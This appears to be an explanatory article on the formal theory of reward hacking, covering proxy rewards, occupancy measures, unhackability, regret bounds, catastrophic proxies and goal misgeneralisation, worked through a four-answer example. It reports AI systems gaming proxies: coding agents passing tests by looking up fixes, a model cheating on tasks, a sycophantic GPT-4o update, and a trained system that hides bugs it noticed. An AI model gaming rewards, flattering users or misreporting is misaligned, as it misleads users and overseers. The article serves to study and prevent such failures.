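# Proxy reward optimisation: formal definitions of alignment and what can be proved

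## Proxy rewards and the parts of a guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Theorists call a score that measures exactly what the designers want the true reward. Training can rarely use it, because computing it takes too many resources and nobody can write it down completely. Developers therefore train on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system does well on the proxy through behaviour that does badly on the true reward.

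Researchers have used mathematics to try to work out when this can happen, how bad it can get and what would rule it out. Their results are guarantees, which are theorems that start from an assumed relation between proxy and true reward and conclude something about how a system trained on the proxy behaves.

### Why training uses a proxy

Suppose a developer wants to train an AI agent to fix bugs in ways the software's maintainers would accept. The maintainers can't read every attempt the agent makes in training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an automatic substitute for their review. A pipeline takes a real bug fix from the code-hosting site GitHub, separates the fix from its tests, and returns the code to its broken state. The agent attempts a repair, a script runs the tests, and the agent earns a reward if they pass. Before the pipeline accepts a script, it checks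 that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the real fix.

That check covers two versions of the code, but the agent can write any version. Some of the tests the Qwen Team examined had nothing to do with the task as described, and others required a typing error as the correct output. An agent can also pass a good test without doing the work, for example by finding the original fix online. An automated review of one Qwen model's training runs flagged 4.3% of them for this, and 72% of the flagged runs passed the tests, compared with 60% of all runs. Training on such a reward reinforces looking up a fix as well as writing one.

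Even after settling on the tests, the developer can choose between different proxy rewards for the same goal. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a binary reward, which a program earns only by passing every test, with a pass-rate reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets a binary reward of 0 and a pass-rate reward of 0.9.

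The Qwen Team argues that no available judge combines broad coverage, resistance to exploitation and low cost. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user meant. A language model acting as judge covers more but is easier to exploit. Expert reviewers do well on both counts but cost too much to use at scale. Outside coding, the proxy is usually even less objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for chat models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer and use its prediction as the reward. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), separates two errors in such reward models: people mislabel answers, and the model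 generalises badly from those labels.

This still happens in newer systems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, one of the newest models in late 2026, cheated in 8% of its runs on ordinary tasks.

### Policies, return and occupancy

The theory usually models an agent acting over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$, which is the Markov property. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each pair of state and action. For a coding agent, the state might be the contents of the repository together with everything the agent has read so far, and the action its next command. Training changes the agent's policy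 $\pi$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

To score a whole policy, one adds up its rewards, giving later ones less weight through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the return of a policy as

$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights sum to one, so the return is a weighted average of reward per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first step has weight 0.1, the second has 0.09, and the first ten together have about 65% of the total weight.

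The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ uses the same weights to count visits instead of rewards. It is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Now, the reward at step $t$ is just $R(s,a)$ for whichever pair the agent is in at that moment, which is the same as the sum of $R(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,a_t=a\}$ over all pairs. Put that sum into the formula for the return. The number $R(s,a)$ depends on neither time nor chance, so it comes out in front of the expectation, and what stays behind is exactly $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. Hence

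$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)=\langle \mu_\pi,R\rangle .$$

This is an inner product: write occupancy and reward as two lists, multiply matching entries and add. Most later proofs rest on this line. Everything about the policy and the environment sits in one list, and everything about what the designers value sits in the other. Replacing the true reward $R$ with a proxy $\tilde R$ leaves the occupancy alone, so

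$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi,R)=\langle \mu_\pi,\tilde R-R\rangle .$$

The proxy's error in evaluating a policy is the average disagreement between the two rewards, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. A large disagreement in a state the policy never visits adds no error, but it starts to add error when training moves the policy there.

The formula can also be read geometrically, with each policy as a point, given by its occupancy measure, and each reward function as a direction in the same space. Training on the proxy pushes the point along the proxy's direction. If the true reward has a different direction, a move may increase one return and decrease the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, attribute the severity of their impossibility results to return being linear in the occupancy measure. Skalse and colleagues omit the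 factor $(1-\gamma)$ from this measure, while Laidlaw and colleagues and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) include it. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of policies, but with $\gamma=0.99$ the returns differ by a factor of 100, and so does any numerical bound on them.

### Four answers to one question

In language-model training, an episode often has a single step, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. With one prompt, the occupancy measure is the probability of each answer, so everything can be calculated by hand.

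Take a model with four possible answers. The base policy is the trusted model before reinforcement learning.

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.199 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 0.001 | −10 | 3 |

The proxy is exactly right about a, b and c but badly wrong about d, which the base policy produces once in a thousand answers. For example, d could be code that passes every test by deleting the user's data.

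The base policy's true return is the inner product of the second and third columns:

$$0.5\cdot 0+0.3\cdot 1+0.199\cdot 2+0.001\cdot(-10)=0.688.$$

Its proxy return is 0.701. The difference of 0.013 is the probability of d times the disagreement of 13 on d. For any policy $\pi$, the difference is $13\,\pi(d)$.

By the usual standards this proxy is good. The covariance of the two rewards under the base policy is 0.584 and their standard deviations are 0.850 (true) and 0.783 (proxy), so the correlation is

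$$r=\frac{0.584}{0.850\times 0.783}\approx 0.88.$$

In practice, the proxy looks even better than that. A designer who draws 100 answers from the base policy has a 90% chance of seeing no d, in which case the two rewards agree perfectly on the sample.

The policy with the highest proxy return nevertheless gives d every time, for a proxy return of 3 and a true return of −10. The best attainable true return is 2, from always giving c. Regret is the best attainable true return minus the policy's own, so the base policy has a regret of 1.312 and the proxy's optimum has a regret of 12, the largest possible here. Even shifting one percentage point of probability from a to d raises the proxy return by 0.03 and lowers the true return by 0.10, whereas shifting it from a to c raises both returns by 0.02.

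In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A clear example came in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such ratings can favour agreeable answers, although a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The company withdrew the update within days. The four-answer example shows the same kind of breakdown, with a correlation of 0.88 under the base policy and exactly −1 under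 a policy that gives c and d half the time each. Goodhart's law does not specify which measures fail, how much optimisation it takes or how much harm results, whereas a theorem must specify all three.

### Reading a guarantee

A short theorem shows what the commitments look like. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most $c$ on every state and action. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy with the highest proxy return and $\pi^*$ one with the highest true return. Then

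$$J(\tilde\pi,R)\;\ge\; J(\tilde\pi,\tilde R)-c\;\ge\; J(\pi^*,\tilde R)-c\;\ge\; J(\pi^*,R)-2c.$$

The middle step holds because no policy scores higher than $\tilde\pi$ on the proxy. The outer two steps use the inner product. If the rewards never differ by more than $c$, their averages under any policy also differ by at most $c$. So the regret of $\tilde\pi$ is at most $2c$.

That statement has four parts that readers can look for in any guarantee: the property it guarantees (regret of at most $2c$), the closeness it assumes between proxy and true reward (a gap of at most $c$ everywhere), the policies or optimiser it covers (an exact maximiser of the proxy) and the strength of its conclusion (it holds for every proxy within $c$). In the example with four answers, $c$ is 13, so the theorem bounds regret at 26, but no policy in the example can have a regret above 12. The guarantee is correct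 but useless here because the closeness assumption allows too large a gap.

Different measures of closeness can give very different results for the same pair of rewards. In the example, the two rewards are 13 apart at the worst answer but only 0.013 apart on average under the base policy, because averaging divides the error on d by a thousand. Laidlaw and colleagues object to worst-case bounds because realistic proxies can be off by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They instead assume a positive correlation under the base policy, which fits how people design rewards. For example, someone managing traffic picks average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. One can also estimate the correlation from samples, provided that someone can supply true scores for the sampled behaviour. However, as the example shows, the assumption only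 weakly limits the proxy's error on behaviour that is rare under the base policy.

That weakness matters less if the guarantee covers fewer policies. Suppose that training may not make d any likelier than it was under the base policy. The best policy on the proxy then gives c with probability 0.999 and d with probability 0.001, for a true return of 1.988 out of a possible 2. Only the set of permitted policies has changed, not the rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues use a softer version of this idea, a penalty for leaving the base policy, and prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Skalse and colleagues instead assume nothing about the path that the optimiser takes. They ask whether a given set contains any two policies that the proxy and true reward rank in opposite orders. They defend this strict test on the ground that researchers understand the optimisers in deep reinforcement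 learning poorly. A theorem about exact maximisers, by contrast, may cover too little, since real training usually stops short of the maximum and the theorem may not apply to the system that a developer has.

The promised property deserves as much suspicion as the assumptions. "No worse than the base policy" and "close to the best attainable" can both sound like safety, but always giving answer b meets only the first. It earns a true return of 1, which beats the base policy's 0.688 but is only half of what c would earn. If the base policy is poor or dangerous, a promise to do no worse is weak. The definitions of alignment in this literature differ mainly in which comparison they use.

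A guarantee also has a conclusion, whose strength often depends on a few words. "For every proxy" means that the conclusion holds for all proxies that satisfy the closeness assumption, which is what someone relying on a guarantee normally needs. "For some proxy" is much less reassuring, but it is enough for a refutation. The example with four answers proves that some proxy with a correlation of 0.87 or more has the worst possible answer as its optimum, which refutes any claim that a correlation that high makes full optimisation safe.

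"With high probability" usually means that the theorem allows a small chance of an unrepresentative sample, and that this chance depends on the sample size. A designer who wants a 95% chance of seeing answer d at least once must draw 2,995 answers from the base policy and obtain a true score for each. If d were ten times rarer, the designer would need about ten times as many. A statement "in the limit" describes what happens as some quantity, such as the amount of data or the optimisation pressure, grows without bound. With ever more pressure towards high proxy reward, the policy in the example tends to d and its true return to −10. This limit doesn't show how many training steps that takes, so a developer deciding when to stop needs a numerical bound.

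## Choosing the property to prove

Proving that a system is aligned requires a definition of "aligned", and researchers have proposed several formal ones that disagree even about simple cases. Some describe a pair of reward functions, so a developer could in principle check them before training starts, while others describe a single policy, however it was produced. A developer who chooses the wrong definition can prove a correct theorem about a system that always gives the same bad answer.

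### Rewards that rank policies alike

The strictest property is identical ordering. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards equivalent on a set of policies if their returns rank the policies in the same order. The returns themselves can differ, since doubling every reward or adding a constant doesn't change the order. A developer could optimise an equivalent proxy to any degree, because every gain in proxy return would also be a gain in true return.

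In the example with four answers, there are four policies that each always give one particular answer. From worst to best, the proxy ranks them a, b, c, d and the true reward ranks them d, a, b, c, so the two rewards are not equivalent. If d is removed from the possible answers, the rewards become the same function and agree on every policy, including policies that mix answers at random.

Unhackability relaxes this by allowing ties. Two rewards form a hackable pair on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

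$$J(\pi,\tilde R)<J(\pi',\tilde R)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R)>J(\pi',R).$$

If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable. The pair in the example is hackable, because moving from always c to always d raises the proxy return from 2 to 3 and lowers the true return from 2 to −10.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the role of ties with a robot that chooses which rooms to clean. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, while the proxy reward is 1 for any room. The proxy ties plans that clean the same number of rooms, but it never reverses the order of two plans. If the true reward for the kitchen is 3 instead, cleaning only the kitchen is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom (3 against 2.5), but the proxy ranks it lower (1 against 2), so this pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable.

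The flat reward for rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2 is also a simplification of the true reward, meaning that it turns some true differences into ties, keeps every true tie, and never reverses an order. Every simplification is unhackable, but some unhackable proxies are not simplifications. For example, suppose all three rooms are truly worth 1 and the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. This proxy never reverses an order, but it ranks the attic above the kitchen, though the true reward ties them.

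A reward of zero for everything gives all policies the same value, so it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to another reward. It is therefore unhackable with every other reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial. Unhackability also depends heavily on which policies are considered. They prove that when every randomised policy is included, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

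The case for such a strict test is that assumptions about the optimiser's path can fail suddenly. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a standard simulation of a running robot. Better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A guarantee limited to the gaits researchers had already seen would not have covered the cartwheel.

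They also concede that the definition is "arguably too strict". It treats overvaluing and undervaluing alike, so a proxy fails even if its only fault is to undervalue some good behaviour that training would never find. Their example is a dishwashing robot whose reward gives no credit for solving climate change. In practice, most errors seem to be overvaluations. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, say that over-optimistic rewards account for most examples in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking. Answer d is an error of this kind. Skalse and colleagues suggest a version that would count a reversal only if it lowers true return by more than some $\varepsilon$. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking.

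### Bounded regret

A developer may not care how the proxy ranks thousands of policies that nobody will deploy. What matters then is the regret of the deployed policy, and the property to prove is

$$J(\pi^*,R)-J(\pi,R)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is a policy with the highest true return. Always giving c has a regret of 0, always giving b has 1, and always giving d has 12.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use a stronger version. They wanted a kind of driving test for robots, a short set of questions that would separate aligned systems from misaligned ones, and so they needed an exact pass mark. Write $V^\pi_R(s)$ for the expected discounted sum of true rewards when policy $\pi$ starts from state $s$, and $V^*_R(s)$ for the best attainable sum from there. The policy is $\varepsilon$-value aligned if

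$$V^*_R(s)-V^\pi_R(s)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

With a single prompt there is one starting state, so $\varepsilon$-value alignment is the same as bounded regret. Suppose instead that an assistant faces a thousand equally common prompts, each with the same four possible answers, and gives c to all of them except one, where it gives d. Its average regret is only 0.012. But $\varepsilon$-value alignment bounds the regret at every state, and the regret at the one bad prompt is 12, so the assistant is $\varepsilon$-value aligned only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 12.

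Exact alignment means $\varepsilon=0$. According to Brown and colleagues, a perfect optimiser of some reward $R'$ achieves it when every policy that is optimal for $R'$ is also optimal for $R$. It is not enough for just one of those policies to be optimal for $R$. For example, every policy is optimal for the all-zero reward, including always giving c and always giving d.

Regret is measured in the same units as the true reward, so a developer can decide how much of it to accept. Requiring it to be exactly zero would remove that choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if its optimal policy earns any less true reward than the true optimum, which puts a proxy that loses a thousandth of a point in the same class as one that leads to d.

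Regret measures distance from the best outcome, not from a harmless one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that regret therefore can't separate beneficial from detrimental behaviour. In the example, a regret of 1 means always giving b, which is a decent answer. If the best available answer were worth 0, the same regret would mean giving an answer worth −1.

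### No worse than the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues think that a definition of reward hacking must exclude absurd proxies and set a threshold below which the true return counts as bad. Training on $-R$, the true reward with its sign reversed, makes the true return collapse, but nobody would call that reward hacking, since $-R$ was never a plausible stand-in for $R$. The threshold matters because a chat model whose answers become mediocre but not terrible falls short of the optimum without being an obvious case of hacking.

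Unhackability does neither job, in their view, and is too restrictive besides. It puts $-R$ in the same class as a proxy with one small reversal. Their alternative does both with the base policy. The requirement of a positive correlation under that policy excludes $-R$, and a policy optimised for a correlated proxy is reward hacking if

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R).$$

The property to prove is the reverse, that the optimised policy's true return is at least as high as the base policy's. Always giving d fails this test because its true return is −10, while the base policy's is 0.688. With d removed, the correlation is exactly 1, and the policy that maximises the proxy has a true return of 2, compared with 0.699 for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call a correlated proxy "hackable" if at least one of its optimal policies has a lower true return than the base policy. Skalse and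 colleagues use the word differently, to describe a pair of reward functions.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in four realistic settings and a small gridworld. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy without restraint lowered the true return below the base policy's. In the traffic simulation, true return fell from about −2,300 to −57,000 because the autonomous cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. This raised the average speed by speeding up traffic on the highway, but it left drivers stuck on the ramps. Three of the settings came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the result shows that the definition fits known cases. It doesn't test how often the definition would flag behaviour that people find acceptable.

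This property is a regret bound in which $\varepsilon$ is the base policy's own regret, 1.312 in the example. A developer can estimate the base policy's true return from scored samples, whereas calculating regret requires knowing the best return that any policy could achieve. However, whether a policy satisfies the property depends on the choice of base policy. Marklund and colleagues add that a single threshold doesn't show how bad a policy is, since a policy earning 0.68 and a policy earning −10 both fall below 0.688. A useful policy can also count as reward hacking. For example, if leaving the user without any answer is worth 0, a policy that earns 0.5 helps the user but still falls below the threshold.

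### Catastrophe under full optimisation

Other definitions describe what unlimited optimisation leads to. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an optimiser as a rule that takes a starting distribution over outcomes, a target to maximise and an amount of power $k$, and returns a new distribution. At $k=0$ the distribution stays the same. As $k$ grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to outcomes that maximise the target.

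The Boltzmann optimiser is a simple case. It multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by $e$ raised to the power of $k$ times the outcome's target value, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With the proxy as target, the true return on the four answers rises from 0.688 to 1.27 at $k=1$ and 1.42 at $k=2$. By $k=10$, nearly all the probability is on d and the true return has fallen to −9.89.

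A proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives each outcome some chance, the true value ends up at or below $\eta$ in the limit. It is catastrophic outright if $\eta$ is the lowest possible true value. With a finite number of outcomes, a proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic exactly when every outcome it scores highest has a true value of $\eta$ or less. In the example, d is the only top scorer and has the lowest true value, so the proxy is catastrophic outright. If d is removed, c becomes the only top scorer and the proxy is no longer catastrophic.

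The repeated "every" makes it a strong claim that a proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic and a weak claim that it is not, because a single optimiser that ends up above $\eta$ is enough to rule the label out. Suppose that the proxy gave c and d the same reward of 2. Starting from the base policy, the Boltzmann optimiser would keep the two answers in their original proportion of 199 to 1 and approach a true return of 1.94. Another optimiser could go straight to d and earn −10, the worst possible outcome, yet the proxy is not $\eta$-catastrophic for any $\eta$ below 2. Cross and colleagues point out that a proxy can escape the label and still do harm under some optimisers. Their definition is best suited to refuting claims of safety, and they use it in their theorems to show how easily catastrophic proxies pass tests of accuracy.

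Marklund and colleagues also define "$\eta$-catastrophic", but with another meaning, so a reader has to check which one a theorem uses. For Cross and colleagues $\eta$ is a level of true value. For Marklund and colleagues it is a fraction between 0 and 1 that marks a position on a scale with two reference points. At the top is the baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$, the expected value if nobody deploys the system. At the bottom is the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

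$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}.$$

The building game Minecraft illustrates the lower point. A player spends months building a city, then considers deploying an AI assistant. The orthogonal value is roughly what the world would be worth as random blocks or empty air. In a small gridworld, the calculated baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an expected value of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

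This scale addresses the objections to regret and to a single threshold because a robot that knocks over a vase scores slightly below the baseline, while one that destroys the city scores at the bottom of the scale. It also avoids using the worst possible value as a reference point, which would describe a malicious system rather than one with an unrelated goal. But it is harder to apply. Formally, the orthogonal value comes from the distribution with the shortest computer program, so it depends on the programming language, although Marklund and colleagues expect similar results with any common language. Their measure of performance also averages over the designer's uncertainty before the design work begins, so it rates a method of building systems, whereas a certifier usually has to judge one finished system.

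### Which properties imply which

Five proxies for the same four answers are enough to distinguish these properties. The true rewards of a, b, c and d are still 0, 1, 2 and −10. The second column covers only the four policies that always give the same answer.

| Proxy rewards for a, b, c, d | Unhackable? | Largest regret of any proxy optimum | Can a proxy optimum fall below the base policy? | Catastrophic? |
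|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | no | 12 | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes | 12 | yes | no |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | yes | 1 | no | no |
| 0, 1, 2, 1.5 | no | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1, 2, 2 | no | 12 | yes | no |

Identical ordering implies every other property a developer would want. It rules out reversals and makes every proxy optimum a true optimum, which has no regret, does at least as well as the base policy and is not catastrophic. None of the five proxies has this property.

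Unhackability implies less than its strictness suggests. It guarantees that at least one of the proxy's optimal policies is truly optimal. Take a truly optimal policy. Under unhackability, any policy with a higher proxy return has at least as high a true return, so it is truly optimal too. An unhackable proxy therefore can't be catastrophic. If the base policy belongs to the set, any policy with a strictly higher proxy return than the base policy also has at least its true return. But unhackability guarantees nothing about policies that tie on the proxy, and if the proxy reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie, including the one that always gives d.

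Low regret doesn't imply unhackability either. A perfect optimiser of the proxy 0, 1, 2, 1.5 chooses c and has no regret, but the proxy still ranks d above a and b. Skalse and colleagues say of unhackability and $\varepsilon$-value alignment that "Neither notion implies the other". This proxy is $\varepsilon$-value aligned but hackable, and the all-zero proxy is the reverse.

Training can also go wrong before it reaches the optimum, even if the optimum scores perfectly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors in proxy rewards by their effect on policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. A bad output may slow progress if its proxy reward lies between the base policy's average and the best output's reward, because the policy can stall near that output. A reward of 1.5 for d falls in that range, since the base policy's average under that proxy is 0.70. A developer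 who stops training early could be left with a policy near d, which a theorem about the optimum would not rule out.

Correlation alone would not have shown which of these proxies are harmless. Under the base policy, the four non-constant proxies have correlations with the true reward between 0.83 and 0.90. The catastrophic proxy has a correlation of 0.88, higher than the 0.83 of the harmless proxy 0, 1, 1, 0.

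The comparison with the base policy seems the most usable of these properties for a developer who already trusts a system, because the developer can estimate both returns. Without a trusted system, a regret bound over every state is a better goal, if anyone can work out the best attainable return. Unhackability suits someone who can list a small set of permitted policies but can't predict what the optimiser will do. Researchers also prove bounds on how far true return drops after its peak in training, and on the probability that a system violates a randomly drawn requirement.

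### What a return leaves out

All these properties compare returns. Two systems with the same occupancy measure in the modelled environment have the same return there under every reward function, even if they would behave very differently in another environment.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced such a case with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It had kept its skill at jumping and dodging, but its behaviour fitted the goal of moving right better than the goal of getting the coin.

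The training reward in this experiment was for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted, so it was not a flawed proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misspecification, where developers give a system an imperfect proxy, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. A perfect reward rules out only misspecification. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" produced the same behaviour, so even zero regret there could not show which goal the agent had learned.

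Langosco and colleagues try to define "goal" precisely. They compare how likely the agent's behaviour is if it is optimising some reward with how likely it is under policies that optimise nothing. If optimisation is the better explanation and the reward in the new environment is low, the policy has misgeneralised. Applying this definition requires evidence from the new environment, and, as Marklund and colleagues note, it doesn't specify what counts as low. More varied training helps, as placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation.

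*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that near-optimal training can leave the wrong goal in place. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal loses at least a substantial amount $C$ of true return there. The proof assumes that distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, that policies optimal for the wrong goal are also optimal for the true goal on all other levels, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. In training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels and nothing on the others, so its average regret is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can accept this one. In deployment, the policy can lose more than $\beta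 C$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, its average regret is at most 0.01 in training but can exceed 0.72 in deployment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising regret against an adversary that picks the levels. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for that objective has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of the modelled levels, because the adversary would otherwise have picked the levels where its regret is higher. Brown and colleagues similarly require low regret in every state instead of on average. The approach works only if the modelled levels include the situations that expose the wrong goal and someone can supply correct rewards there. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, current methods based on this idea misgeneralised less than standard training but did not always find the right policy.

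Outside the modelled environment, even complete knowledge of an agent's past behaviour may not be enough to predict its choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how each one affects patients in the environment where people have observed the AI. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. They construct two internal models of the world that fit all the earlier observations equally well. Under one model, the expected outcomes of the two treatments for the new patients are 0.2 and 0.8, so the AI would choose the second treatment. Under the other, they are 0.8 and 0.4, so it would choose the first. Observers can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, so they can't rule out either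 choice. In some other cases they can rule out certain choices, especially if the new conditions were common in the old data.

Deception raises a related problem. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines one agent as deceiving another when it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about some proposition, and the first does not believe that proposition. None of these conditions refers to return. A system that misleads its user can give the same answer and earn the same reward as one that makes an honest mistake. A designer could in theory write a true reward that penalises deception, but the model's states would then have to include what the system believes and intends, or at least how it would act if circumstances changed.

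In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how far feedback on behaviour can make a system honest. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. Suppose that a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and that every label in training is right. One system learns to report whether it thinks the code is correct, and another learns to predict the engineer's label. They earn the same rewards until they meet a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second system then calls the code correct, even if it has noticed the bug.

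The theorem covers any training strategy that does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally on the training distributions. If the evaluator never errs in training but would err elsewhere, such a strategy may produce the system that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system becomes an imitator. Like the catastrophe results, the first theorem proves that a bad outcome is possible but gives no probability for it. It also does not rule out training strategies that use other evidence to favour honest systems. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, as one source of such evidence.

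## Checking whether unlimited optimisation can be safe

Two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable over all randomised policies only if they rank the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that this also holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it. A useful proxy is therefore safe to optimise without limit over such a set only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does.

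Ordinary functions don't have this problem. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work, compares two functions common in machine learning: ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that always rises. They never rank two numbers in opposite orders, but they aren't equivalent, because only ReLU ranks all negative numbers equally. Two rewards can't be related like this, because a return is an average and randomised policies can reach the averages in between.

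### Mixing the best policy with the worst

The proof is shortest for non-stationary policies, whose actions can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy $\pi^*$ maximises both returns, and some policy $\pi_\perp$ minimises both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy chosen at random at the start, which is $\pi^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ otherwise. Both returns of $\pi_\lambda$ increase linearly as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1.

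Any other policy $\pi$ has the same true return as $\pi_\alpha$ for exactly one $\alpha$, and the same proxy return as $\pi_\beta$ for exactly one $\beta$. If $\alpha<\beta$, the mixture halfway between $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ has a higher true return than $\pi$ and a lower proxy return, so the reward pair is hackable. If $\alpha>\beta$, the mixture has a lower true return and a higher proxy return, so the pair is again hackable. So if the pair is unhackable, $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy. Both returns increase with $\alpha$, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

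With a single prompt, mixing policies is the same as mixing answers, so the argument applies directly to the four answers. The proxy 0, 1, 1, 0 never reverses the order of the four policies that always give one answer. Under both rewards, always giving c is a best policy and always giving d is a worst one. Always giving a has a true return of 0, the same as a mixture that gives c with probability 10/12 and d otherwise. Its proxy return is also 0, which a mixture of c and d matches only if it never gives c. Halfway between these two mixtures, a policy that gives c with probability 5/12 and d otherwise has a proxy return of 0.42 and a true return of −5. Switching from always giving a to this policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

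### The geometry of stationary policies

A stationary policy's actions depend only on the current state, so they can't depend on an earlier coin toss. In Skalse and colleagues' hallway example, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" should mean picking a direction and sticking to it, but a stationary policy that averages the two picks a new direction at every step. The proof for stationary policies therefore mixes occupancy measures instead.

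Skalse and colleagues first show that the occupancy measures of an open set of policies fill a solid region. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the region has $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, because in each state the probability of the last action follows from the others. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the occupancy measures of any two policies with the same true return, and let $\hat f$ be a point inside the region. Shrinking the triangle formed by these three points towards $\hat f$ eventually brings it inside the region. The shrunken copies of $f$ and $f'$ still have equal true returns, because return is linear in occupancy.

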